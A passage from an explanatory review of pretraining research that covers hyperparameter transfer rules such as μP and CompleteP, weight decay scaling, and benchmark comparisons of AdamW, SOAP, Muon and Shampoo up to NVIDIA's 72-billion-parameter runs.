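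Li and Maddison provide independent evidence that the structure of the quadratic bowl helps with extrapolation. They fit their formula without the large runs, which makes this a stricter test of forecasting than following a run from one of its own checkpoints. The formula's predictions are more sensitive to the learning rate than real models are, and they leave open whether it can be used to choose a learning rate.

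All of this work predicts loss. The quadratic model includes only distances, steepnesses and noise levels, so it cannot forecast whether a language model will be honest or which dangerous tasks it will be able to help with. Even for ability, loss is an imperfect guide. In the OLMo experiment with growing batches, the run with the lower loss did slightly worse on benchmark questions. Developers also shape behavior in later stages of training, which none of these experiments included.

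### Kakade's case for the quadratic model

Kakade's July 2026 conference talk, *How Far Can Quadratics Take Us?*, brought most of these results together. Kakade argued that the quadratic model helps save both compute and serial time in practical pretraining, and gave Seesaw and the anytime schedules as examples. A second talk, *How far does Taylor's Theorem take us in deep learning?*, covered the tests on the 150-million-parameter model.

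The two schedules are the best support for Kakade's claim that theory can change how people train models, since both were derived from a quadratic model and then worked on language models. But developers had already found some of this by trial and error. Meta and the Allen Institute had trained Llama and OLMo with growing batches, and many developers had replaced cosine schedules with ones that hold the learning rate constant for most of a run. The theory added a rule for how far to lower the learning rate when the batch grows, and a limit on how aggressive the schedule can be.

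The abstract also suggests that the model "captures fundamental limits about what any first-order method can achieve", meaning any method that uses only gradients. The proofs so far cover only heavy-ball momentum and one family of accelerated methods, both on linear regression.

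## How can settings tuned on a small model be reused on a large one?

A developer can reuse settings from a small model by rescaling them to fit the large model's width and depth. Copying them unchanged often fails, because a learning rate that suits a narrow network can be far too high for a wide one. Rescaling is meant to make each training step change the network's internal signals by about the same amount at any size. Greg Yang and Edward Hu published a rescaling rule for width in 2021, and Harvard researchers have since helped extend it to depth and to mixture-of-experts models.

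### Why the best learning rate drifts

A neuron in a hidden layer of width $n$ receives $n$ inputs $x_j$, each of typical size 1, and computes $y = \sum_j w_j x_j$. Developers usually start with random weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$. The terms of the sum have random signs and mostly cancel, so $y$ has typical size 1 at any width.

A training step changes $y$ by $\Delta y = \sum_j \Delta w_j\,x_j$. For a single training example, the gradient for $w_j$ is $x_j$ times a number $\delta$ that is the same for all the neuron's weights. AdamW divides out the gradient's size, so each weight moves by about $\eta$ in the direction of $-\delta x_j$. All the terms $\Delta w_j x_j$ then have the same sign and nothing cancels:

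$$|\Delta y| \approx \eta\,n \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \eta \propto \frac{1}{n}\ \text{ keeps the change constant}$$

Suppose 0.001 is the best learning rate at width 256. One step then changes $y$ by about 0.26, a moderate change when $y$ is typically about 1 in size. At width 4,096, the same rate would change $y$ by about 4.1, outweighing the value the neuron had computed. The width is 16 times larger, so the rule divides the learning rate by 16, to 0.0000625, which brings the change back to about 0.26.

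Some layers don't need this correction. The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, looks up one row per token and doesn't sum across the width, so its learning rate should stay the same. Lowering a single rate for the whole network would leave a wide model's embeddings almost untrained. Yang and Hu's maximal update parameterization, or μP, therefore has a separate rule for each type of layer. These rules let every layer change as much as possible without the change growing with width.

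Yang and Hu derived μP for SGD, then extended it to Adam in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) with co-authors who included OpenAI staff. Under standard rules, the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted about tenfold as its width grew from 256 to 8,192, and the narrowest network's best rate gave very poor results on the widest one. Under μP, the best rate stayed the same. Transfer across depth was less reliable. It worked only for transformers that normalize signals before each block, and even in those, the best size for the initial weights changed with depth.

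### From width to depth

A transformer adds the output of each block to a running signal, called the residual stream. With $L$ blocks, $h_\ell$ for the signal before block $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ for what the block computes,

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + L^{-\alpha}\,F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Standard transformers use $\alpha = 0$, which means no scaling. The outputs of different blocks are unrelated at the start of training, so $L$ outputs of size 1 add up to a signal of size $\sqrt{L}$. Setting $\alpha = 1/2$ divides each output by $\sqrt{L}$, which keeps the size of the total constant as $L$ grows.

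In *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023), Bordelon, Noci, Pehlevan and colleagues at Harvard, ETH Zurich and Princeton combined this factor with μP. For convolutional networks trained on a small image dataset, the best learning rate transferred across width with μP alone, but across depth only with the new factor. Normalization layers, which most practical networks have, partly improved transfer across depth without the factor. The learning rate also transferred in vision transformers trained with Adam.

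To explain this, the researchers used dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics. It tracks averages over a layer's neurons instead of individual weights, for example how similarly a layer responds to two images. They showed that these averages approach a limit as width and depth grow together, and that the network still learns new features in that limit. Networks close to the limit should therefore have nearly the same best settings. Zhang and colleagues later applied this argument to the critical batch size. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) found the same pattern in a simpler type of network, where the theory correctly predicted that settings would transfer only with the factor.

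The choice of 1/√L ($\alpha = 1/2$) was still disputed. Yang and other colleagues had also studied depth and concluded that $\alpha = 1/2$ worked best in practice, but that true transfer across depth was impossible for any $\alpha$.

### CompleteP

In *Don't be lazy*, Dey and colleagues argued for $\alpha = 1$, which divides each block's output by the number of layers. They named the resulting set of rules CompleteP. Their argument starts from a network with one neuron per layer and two weights per block, $F(h) = w_2 w_1 h$. When training changes both weights, the block's output changes by

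$$L^{-\alpha}\,(w_2\,\Delta w_1 + w_1\,\Delta w_2)\,h \;+\; L^{-\alpha}\,\Delta w_1\,\Delta w_2\,h$$

The part in brackets is linear in the changes, and the last term is their product. The changes from different blocks tend to add up, so each block should contribute about $1/L$ to keep the total constant. Setting $L^{-\alpha}\Delta w = 1/L$ gives $\Delta w = L^{\alpha-1}$. The product term then has size $L^{\alpha-2}$, which is $L^{\alpha-1}$ times the linear part.

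With $\alpha = 1/2$, this ratio is 1/√L, so the product part is half as large as the linear part at 4 layers and a tenth as large at 100. Each block of a very deep network would then behave almost as a linear function of its own weights, which researchers call lazy learning. The best settings for a shallow network depend on both parts, so there is little reason to expect them to suit a deep network in which the product part has nearly vanished. With $\alpha = 1$, the ratio does not depend on depth, so every block keeps learning nonlinearly.

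CompleteP also has rules for normalization layers, weight decay and AdamW's $\epsilon$. The table shows the main rules applied to a model scaled up from width 256 and 2 layers to width 4,096 and 32 layers. The starting values are only examples.

| Setting | Rule | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, hidden layers | Divide by width ratio | 0.001 | 0.0000625 |
| Weight decay, hidden layers | Multiply by width ratio | 0.1 | 1.6 |
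| Size of initial hidden weights | Divide by root of width ratio | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Learning rate, embeddings | Keep | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Factor on final token scores | Divide by width ratio | 1 | 1/16 |
| Factor on each block's output | Divide by depth ratio | 1 | 1/16 |

Dey and colleagues tested transfer on language models with 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens. The best learning rate and initial weight size stayed the same across depths with CompleteP ($\alpha = 1$), but changed with depth under standard rules, μP and $\alpha = 1/2$. When they trained on 20 tokens per parameter, every method became less sensitive to the learning rate, though CompleteP still reached the lowest loss.

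*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflict with the 2023 result. A block with only one weight matrix has no product term, so 1/√L is acceptable, but blocks with two or more matrices, including those in transformers, need 1/L. Most of the 2023 experiments used blocks with a single convolution, which fits this account. However, settings also transferred well with 1/√L in the 2023 vision transformer experiments, so the wrong factor seems to do little harm in some small tests.

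### How much compute does CompleteP save?

To measure the savings, Dey and colleagues trained models with about 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. At each size they tried 7 to 10 shapes, from wide and shallow to narrow and deep, with 20 tokens of training data per parameter. They tuned the settings on models with 2 layers and transferred them by each set of rules. They then used fitted scaling laws to convert differences in loss into compute. These are the results for the largest size:

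| Shape | Rules | Loss | Compute saved against μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1,984, 32 layers | μP | 2.302 | – |
| | α = 1/2 | 2.326 | −19.6% |
| | CompleteP | 2.286 | 11.8% |
| Width 832, 179 layers | μP | 2.386 | – |
| | α = 1/2 | 2.417 | −23.7% |
| | CompleteP | 2.330 | 34.4% |

The relevant saving for most developers is 11.8%. Even with CompleteP, the 179-layer model ended at a higher loss than the 32-layer model with plain μP, so the 34.4% applies only to someone who has another reason to build a very deep network, such as hardware with little memory that can load one layer at a time. CompleteP lets models be deeper and narrower with less increase in loss. At 1.5 billion parameters, the width could fall to about 12 times the number of layers before the loss rose by 1%, compared with about 39 times under μP.

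Part of the saving comes from how the test was designed. μP has no rule for depth, so it was at a disadvantage when settings came from a model with only 2 layers. A developer who tunes on a narrow model with the full number of layers doesn't need depth transfer and would probably gain less. Each scaling law was also fitted to only three points. CompleteP did keep its advantage with ten times as much data per parameter, lowering the loss of the best-shaped 300-million-parameter model from 2.451 to 2.443.

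### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest language models replace some of their layers with a mixture of experts. Each of these layers has many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Developers may also need new settings for the number of experts, the size of each expert and the router.

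*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, January 2026) extended CompleteP to mixture-of-experts models. Its rules average the outputs of the active experts and lower the learning rates of the router and the experts in proportion to the model's width. If each expert gets wider relative to the model, its output weights also get smaller initial values and a lower learning rate.

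The rules require the share of active experts to stay fixed. If a quarter of the experts are active, each expert processes about a quarter of the tokens in a batch. Changing the share would change the effective batch size for the experts but not for the rest of the network, so the same settings would be unlikely to suit both. Jiang and colleagues used mean field theory to show that, with a fixed share, training approaches a limit that does not depend on the number or size of the experts.

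They began with a model that had 8 layers, a width of 512 and 4 experts per layer, one of which was active. They enlarged its width, depth, number of experts or expert size, one at a time, and trained each version on 1 billion tokens. The best learning rate and initial weight size stayed roughly constant from 51 million to about 2 billion total parameters. For the largest models, 1 billion tokens is about half a token per parameter, far less than developers use in practice. Models trained for longer with the transferred settings performed well against tuned models without experts.

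Vankadara, Haas and colleagues published a partial correction, *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, in May 2026. They derived nearly the same rules for models in which width, expert size and number of experts all grow together, but found that these rules did not reliably transfer the learning rate and that larger models sometimes did worse. This happens because the layer averages the outputs of experts that start with independent random weights, so the average of $K$ outputs shrinks as 1/√K. With 64 active experts, the average is an eighth the size of a single expert's output, which weakens early learning through the layer in larger models.

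Their remedy depends on how the model grows. If all the dimensions grow together, every expert should start with the same weights, so that averaging no longer shrinks the output. If everything grows except the size of each expert, the experts' output weights should start larger. With these changes, settings transferred successfully in language models of up to 2.5 billion parameters, though much of the comparison with μP used small image classifiers. The findings are compatible with those of Jiang and colleagues, who enlarged one dimension at a time, while Vankadara and colleagues enlarged several at once.

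### Rules for matrix-based optimizers

CompleteP's rules are for AdamW, and other optimizers need their own. Zheng and colleagues, at Renmin University and ByteDance, derived rules for Muon, Shampoo, SOAP and several others from a single condition on how much each weight matrix and its update can amplify an input. Matrix-based optimizers keep more of their speed advantage on large models when their settings transfer correctly.

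*Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues, November 2026) extended CompleteP to Scion, a relative of Muon. For hidden layers, Scion and Muon both limit how much an update can stretch any input, whereas AdamW limits how far each weight moves. Limiting the stretch gives an update a similar effect at any width, so the learning rate needs no correction for width. The $1/L$ factor worked for depth, although the proof differs from the one for AdamW. The team observed transfer in a small language model, a vision transformer and an image network without attention.

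*Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (Zhao, 2026) points out that existing rules for Muon often guarantee the right sizes only near the start of training. It proposes removing the part of each update that acts along the weight matrix's strongest direction, which keeps the matrix's maximum stretch constant as long as steps are small.

### Does weight decay matter more than μP?

The derivation of the $1/n$ rule assumed that each update lines up with the layer's inputs while the weights do not. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on Llama-style language models and found that it holds only briefly at the start of training.

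One reason is that real batches contain many examples. The update from one example lines up perfectly with that example's own inputs, but the updates from the other examples also change its output. If the examples are unrelated, each of these other effects has a random sign and is weaker than the example's own effect by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the width. With $B$ examples in the batch, they add up to about $\sqrt{B/n}$ times the example's own effect. This factor is about 23 for the 1,048,576 tokens per batch in these experiments and a width of 2,048. The total change then grows as $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$.

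After enough training steps, the weights consist mostly of past updates, so they line up with the inputs about as well as a new update does. A given percentage change in the weights then produces about the same percentage change in the output at any width. Wide and narrow models should therefore make the same relative changes to their weights.

Weight decay controls the size of these relative changes. In a simplified model with random updates, each AdamW step adds about $\eta^2$ to a weight's average square, while decay removes a fraction $2\eta\lambda$ of it. The two balance when

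$$w^2 = \frac{\eta}{2\lambda} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{\eta}{w} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, each step changes a weight by about 1.4% of its size. Under μP, a model 16 times as wide has a learning rate 16 times lower, so the change falls to 0.35% if $\lambda$ stays the same. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.6 restores the 1.4%, which in effect cancels the μP correction for the later part of training.

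The experiments support this account. On models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the learning rate transferred well only when the researchers raised $\lambda$ with width. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) had also found that transfer failed with the common form of weight decay. CompleteP already includes the correction.

Kosson and colleagues concluded that μP helps mainly by making early updates smaller in wide models. To test this, they replaced μP's learning-rate correction with a longer warm-up in which the rate rose exponentially. The learning rate then transferred well, although μP with corrected decay was slightly more stable at high rates. A longer linear warm-up did not work as well.

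This is a serious challenge to the explanation based on infinitely wide networks. That theory applies when a network's width is much larger than the batch size, but in language models the batch size is larger than the width. The theory also leaves open a puzzle that *Tensor Programs V* raised in 2022. If a small model were close enough to the infinite-width limit to train exactly like a large one, there would be no reason to build the large one. Transfer is useful only because the best settings stop changing at a much smaller width than the loss does, and *Tensor Programs V* did not explain why. The rules for dense models are therefore better supported than the explanations of why they work, and some of the most useful parts, such as the correction to weight decay, came largely from experiments.

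### What tuning on a small model saves

The largest direct test in *Tensor Programs V* used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The team tuned its settings on a model of width 256 with about 40 million parameters, or 168 times fewer. The whole search used 7% as much compute as training the large model once. The large model's final loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. Some of that gain may have come from other differences, because the rerun encoded word positions differently and used less precise arithmetic.

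A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Training the small model takes 1/168 as much compute per token as training the large one, so 100 trials on a tenth of the data would use about 6% of the compute for one full training run of the large model. The same 100 trials on the large model would use as much compute as ten full runs.

No developer would run that search, so the 168-fold saving overstates the practical benefit. A fairer comparison gives both methods the same amount of compute. In a translation test, the compute needed for 5 trials on the full model was enough for 64 on a model a quarter as wide. The median score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 without. The difference was larger for unlucky searches, with 25th-percentile scores of 35.27 with transfer and 33.62 without. Copying the small model's settings without μP made training diverge.

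The search also takes a smaller share of the compute as the target model grows. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data takes 100 times the compute to train, so a search that used 7% of the original run's compute would use 0.07% of the new one's. One search can also provide settings for a family of models. *Tensor Programs V* suggests that the small model should have a width of at least about 256 and train for at least 5,000 steps.

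The main theories also assume that both models train on the same number of tokens, while developers usually give larger models more. Dey and colleagues found that CompleteP still worked when data grew with model size, in models with up to 1.9 billion total parameters. A developer training a model hundreds of times larger would still have reason to check the transferred settings on a few models of intermediate size.

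## How much faster do these optimizers make training at scale?

In independent tests, well-tuned AdamW needed about 1.1 to 1.4 times as much training as SOAP or Muon to reach the same loss. Those tests only covered models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and researchers disagree about whether the advantage shrinks as models grow. NVIDIA has since trained models of up to 72 billion parameters with matrix-based optimizers, which generally beat AdamW, but its runs were tuned less carefully than those in the smaller tests.

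### Muon

Muon (MomentUm Orthogonalized by Newton-Schulz) is SOAP's main rival. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and at least one developer has since used it to train a trillion-parameter model.

Any matrix, including a layer's momentum $M$, can be written as a product $U\Sigma V^\top$, its singular value decomposition. $U$ and $V$ only rotate. $\Sigma$ is diagonal and holds the singular values, the amounts by which $M$ stretches an input along different directions. Muon sets all of these to 1:

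$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,G_t \qquad\qquad W_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,W_{t-1} - \eta\,c\,UV^\top$$

The constant $c$ scales the update according to the layer's dimensions. If the momentum $M$ has singular values of 10 and 0.1, an update proportional to $M$ would change the layer 100 times as much along the first direction as along the second, while Muon changes it equally along both.

Computing this decomposition at every step would be slow on AI chips. Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It divides $M$ by its overall size, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats

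$$X \leftarrow pX + q\,(XX^\top)X + r\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

Each round leaves $U$ and $V$ unchanged and turns every singular value $\sigma$ into $p\sigma + q\sigma^3 + r\sigma^5$. With the textbook coefficients $p = 1.5$, $q = -0.5$ and $r = 0$, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00 over four rounds. A value of 0.01 would take about 13 rounds to get close to 1, so Muon uses coefficients that raise small values faster.

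Shampoo gives the same direction if it uses only the current gradient instead of a running total. Write $G = U\Sigma V^\top$. Then $L = GG^\top = U\Sigma^2U^\top$ and $R = G^\top G = V\Sigma^2V^\top$, and the original Shampoo update is

$$L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4} = (U\Sigma^{-1/2}U^\top)(U\Sigma V^\top)(V\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top) = UV^\top$$

Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed this out in 2024. SOAP reduces to the same update because, in its rotated coordinates, a single gradient is the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$, and Adam without averaging divides each entry by its own size.

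In practice, Shampoo and SOAP average $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$ over many steps, which captures how the gradient varies, including its noise. Muon averages only the gradient, so it needs less memory. In the units used earlier for a square layer, Muon stores 2, AdamW 3 and SOAP 7. Practitioners usually apply Muon to the hidden layers and AdamW to the embeddings and the output layer.

### Do the gains survive equal tuning?

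The SOAP paper's reduction of over 40% in training steps is a speedup of about 1.7 times by step count, and papers on other optimizers claimed twofold speedups. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford (2025) argued that many such figures came from weak AdamW baselines. They took the GPT-3 training recipe, which several papers had used as their baseline, and changed only the learning rate, which made AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast.

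They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They tuned batch size too, so AdamW could run at the size that worked best for it.

The fastest optimizers were all matrix-based. No optimizer cut the tokens needed by more than a factor of 1.4, and SOAP and Muon cut them by a factor of about 1.3 on the smallest model. This agrees with the original SOAP result at the smaller batch size, where SOAP took 25% fewer steps, also a factor of about 1.3. On the 1.2-billion-parameter model, with 8 times the Chinchilla-optimal data, the factor fell to about 1.1. SOAP steps took 8% longer than AdamW steps in the original large-batch tests, and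 the same slowdown here would cancel most of that gain in clock time.

Wen and colleagues tuned the settings directly for models of up to 520 million parameters but extrapolated them for their largest model. The decline could therefore come from the optimizers or from the extrapolation.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), at EPFL in Switzerland, trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* and got worse results for SOAP. At 720 million parameters, SOAP beat AdamW in runs up to about the Chinchilla-optimal length, but AdamW overtook it when they trained on 48 billion tokens. SOAP's original lead over AdamW also depended on other training choices. With a model and batch size close to those in the SOAP paper, AdamW beat SOAP even at the Chinchilla-optimal length when they used stronger weight decay, lowered the learning rate to 1% of its peak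 instead of 10%, and removed an extra penalty on large token scores.

But they chose most settings on short runs and reused them for longer ones, which may have put SOAP at a disadvantage late in training. In their longest test of a small mixture-of-experts model, SOAP came first. They also found that SOAP slowed down the most in clock time as models grew. However, they measured this on one chip with only 16 sequences per batch, which exaggerates how much SOAP's extra work slows training.

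In a small reproduction, Lu, Wang and Liu (2025, *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening*) also found no clear advantage for SOAP. On a character-level model with 10.6 million parameters, SOAP approached its final loss faster than AdamW but ended at 1.465, compared with AdamW's 1.463. The model was trained on 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, so it had about ten parameters per character. The result is weak evidence about pretraining, where data is plentiful and a faster fall in loss is the main benefit.

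### Transferring settings to larger models

Qiu, Chen and colleagues at New York University replied to the Stanford study in December 2025 with *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They argued that the gains had shrunk with model size because researchers had scaled the settings badly. Small errors matter because loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute.

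The researchers derived μP-style rules for SOAP, Shampoo and Muon. Muon's learning rate needs no correction for width in the hidden layers. The rules for SOAP worked well only when the researchers divided each layer into blocks of fixed size and rotated each block separately. For all the optimizers, the fraction by which weight decay shrinks the weights at each step should be inversely proportional to width, at least when training data grows with the model.

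With these rules, the team tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model and transferred the settings to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a compute speed-up of about 1.4 times over a well-tuned AdamW. With unscaled settings, the advantage disappeared quickly as models grew. When the researchers gave Muon the learning-rate and decay rules that suit AdamW, its speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1 times. Halving or doubling the transferred learning rates and decay on the larger models never improved the loss.

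This shows that bad scaling can produce a decline like the one Wen and colleagues saw, but it doesn't prove that bad scaling caused theirs. Wen and colleagues had not simply copied settings from a small model, and their factor of 1.1 came from runs with 8 times the Chinchilla-optimal data. Qiu and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the advantage may hold as models grow but shrink as training gets longer. Their compute figures also leave out the optimizer's own arithmetic. But their batches held only about 130,000 tokens, and matrix-based optimizers usually gain more with larger batches, so they regard 1.4 as a lower bound.

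A faster optimizer also changes how a developer should divide compute between model size and data. In these experiments, the best ratio was 9.6 tokens per parameter for Adam and 7.4 for Muon, so a developer who switches to Muon should train a somewhat larger model on less data.

### NVIDIA's runs with up to 72 billion parameters

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests at a much larger scale. The largest took about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, more than 15,000 times the compute of the 150-million-parameter run described at the start. The tests covered models of up to 72 billion parameters, up to 3 trillion tokens of data and batches of up to 100 million tokens, though no single run combined all three maximums.

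| Model | Optimizers | Longest run | Largest batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion parameters, 8 billion active | Muon, AdamW | 1 trillion tokens | 50 million tokens |
| 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active (Nemotron) | Muon, AdamW | 3 trillion tokens | 75 million tokens |
| 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active (Qwen3) | SOAP, Muon | 1 trillion tokens | 100 million tokens |

The three models in the table use a mixture of experts, which helps with large batches. In the Qwen3 model, each token goes to 8 of 128 experts, so an average expert receives about 6 million tokens of a 100-million-token batch. Attention layers and other shared parts still process the whole batch.

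On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon with batches of 50 million tokens reached a lower loss than AdamW with batches of 25 million after the same amount of data, and so in roughly half as many steps. Muon scored higher on coding tests (63.5 against 59.0 on average) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). On the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, with both optimizers using batches of 25 million tokens, Muon matched AdamW on coding and beat it on mathematics (82.5 against 79.7).

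AdamW got worse when the team doubled its batch from 25 million to 50 million tokens. It was probably already past its critical batch size at 25 million. The Harvard law gives a critical batch size of about 8 million tokens for a run of 1 trillion tokens, although this extrapolates far beyond the original measurements, which did not include mixture-of-experts models. Part of Muon's advantage at 25 million tokens may therefore come from a batch that was too large for AdamW.

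### Why SOAP failed on an 8-billion-parameter model

Training with the original SOAP code became unstable in NVIDIA's tests. With batches of 12.5 million tokens, the gradient size and loss of a 621-million-parameter model spiked repeatedly before settling. A dense model with 8 billion parameters diverged and ended up much worse than it did with AdamW.

Khona and colleagues traced this to outdated axes. The code refreshes the axes only every ten steps and leaves out the current gradient when calculating them. Ten steps cover 20 million tokens with the original experiments' batches of 2 million, but 250 million with batches of 25 million. Early in training, the gradient's correlations can change a lot over that much data. Refreshing the axes at every step was not enough, but also including the current gradient removed the problem. SOAP then reached about the same loss as Muon.

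The team made SOAP more stable still by changing how it estimates $L$ and $R$. The new method, KL-Shampoo, comes from Lin, Lowe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Shampoo and SOAP via Kullback-Leibler Minimization*. Morwani and colleagues had analyzed Shampoo by looking for the Kronecker product closest to $H$ in squared error, which depends mostly on the largest entries. Lin and colleagues minimized the KL divergence instead, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a layer with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, this gives

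$$L \leftarrow \beta_2 L + \frac{1-\beta_2}{n}\,G R^{-1} G^\top \qquad\qquad R \leftarrow \beta_2 R + \frac{1-\beta_2}{m}\,G^\top L^{-1} G$$

KL-Shampoo differs from Shampoo in having an inverse matrix in the middle of each product. Suppose one column of the gradient is typically 100 times as large as the others. In Shampoo's $L$, that column counts 10,000 times as much as any other. KL-Shampoo divides each column's contribution by the column's typical squared size, so all columns count about equally in measuring how the rows vary together. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) derives the same kind of coupled condition from the goal of making both the rows and the columns of the update uncorrelated and equal in size. It also proves that KL-Shampoo converges to Muon's direction, $UV^\top$, when KL-Shampoo uses only the current gradient.

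KL-Shampoo's matrices are also less prone to rounding error. In a direction where the gradient has singular value $\sigma$, Shampoo's $L$ and $R$ both have an eigenvalue of about $\sigma^2$. In KL-Shampoo, the eigenvalue of $L$ settles at $\sigma^2$ divided by that of $R$, so if the two are equal, each is about $\sigma$. When the largest singular value is 10,000 times the smallest, KL-Shampoo's eigenvalues therefore span a factor of 10,000, while Shampoo's span a factor of 100 million, which is more than the roughly seven digits of 32-bit arithmetic can represent accurately.

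On the Qwen3 model, using these estimates inside SOAP lowered the loss and led to fewer spikes. The combination, KL-SOAP, stayed slightly ahead of Muon for most of the run, and Khona and colleagues recommend it over Muon for developers with enough memory. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, however, KL-Shampoo did better than KL-SOAP, and it needed less memory because it does not run Adam in the rotated coordinates.

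### How much tuning did NVIDIA do?

KL-SOAP's lead over Muon is small enough that tuning could reverse it, and Khona and colleagues did not tune $\epsilon$ systematically for either optimizer. Some of the gap may also come from Muon's approximation of $UV^\top$, since a version that computed it exactly did slightly better than standard Muon.

NVIDIA also did not search for each optimizer's best learning rate. It used the same learning rate for all three, after scaling Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's. SOAP's updates were already that size. Qiu and colleagues consider this scaling incorrect for Muon when model width changes. For larger batches, NVIDIA raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. If these rules were wrong, Muon and SOAP probably performed worse than they could have.

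Other choices may have hurt AdamW. The team did not retune $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$ at larger batch sizes, leaving that for future work, whereas the Harvard researchers retuned $\beta_2$ for every batch size when they measured the critical batch size. In the comparison on the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon's batch size grew from 2 million tokens early in training, while AdamW's stayed fixed. Khona and colleagues tried the growing batch with AdamW on the smaller Nemotron model, but AdamW still performed poorly at a batch size of 50 million tokens.

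The study therefore gives good evidence that matrix-based optimizers work on large models and tolerate large batches, but it does not show whether the token saving at this scale is closer to 1.1 or 1.4. Standard software splits each weight matrix among many chips, but SOAP and Muon need whole matrices, a problem the original SOAP tests had left open. NVIDIA solved it by giving each chip complete layers to update and sending out the results while the next batch is already being processed, which hides much of the delay.

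### The best optimizer depends on batch size

*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, October 2026) retuned five optimizers at each of several batch sizes. Each run trained a small language model, with about 85 million hidden-layer weights, on 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, by up to 0.012. At 2 million, it fell to third place, 0.021 behind Shampoo, the optimizer it was designed to improve. Muon beat Shampoo by 0.0035 at 512,000 tokens and lost to it by 0.0037 at 2 million.

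SOAP still beat AdamW at the largest batch size, so the original claim that it suits large batches better holds. But the ranking of SOAP, Muon and Shampoo may change with batch size. Batch size also has to be judged against the length of the run. In these tests, batches of 2 million tokens left only about 850 steps, while NVIDIA's trillion-token runs still had about 10,000 steps with batches of 100 million tokens.

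The researchers used a quadratic model to explain how optimizer rankings can reverse as batch size changes. Newton's method divides the gradient along each axis by the steepness there, so it makes equal progress in steep and flat directions. But dividing by a steepness of 0.01 also multiplies the noise along that axis by 100. With small batches, this noise can outweigh the benefit of faster progress. They proved that plain SGD can beat Newton's method at a batch size of 1 and lose to it at a very large one, even with the best learning rate and momentum for each. The proof doesn't cover Shampoo or SOAP, so it offers only a possible explanation for why those two change places.

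They tested the idea by raising Muon's batch size 16-fold partway through training, and the loss rose above that of the original run. When they kept small-batch updates in the 768 steepest directions, out of about 85 million, up to 59.5% of the gap in loss disappeared over the next 8% of training. Doing the same with 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%.

The same paper tested 216 rules for adjusting Muon's settings to a new batch size. In language modeling, raising learning rates in proportion to the square root of the batch size worked best for batches of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. For batches of 1 million tokens or more, keeping learning rates fixed and raising weight decay in proportion to the batch size worked better. NVIDIA used the square-root rule, so its results may understate Muon's performance at large batch sizes, though the rule could work differently on much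 larger models.

### Do the gains carry over to distillation?

All these comparisons concern pretraining. Developers also use distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher. In *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?*, Ghita and Desai (2026) tested at NVIDIA whether the gains carry over to distillation, using already trained Qwen students with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

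No matrix-based optimizer had a consistent advantage. AdamW generally matched the teacher most closely after 1,683 steps. SOAP often came close but took two to three times as long in clock time. On the 32-billion-parameter student, SOAP took 4.3 times as long, and the researchers stopped after 561 steps. Much of this delay came from software that repeated SOAP's work on every chip instead of dividing it. The researchers applied Muon to the embeddings and the output layer, which the usual recipe doesn't do, so standard Muon might do better. Still, a developer can't assume that a 1.4-fold gain in pretraining applies to the short training stages after it.

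### How much speed is left to gain?

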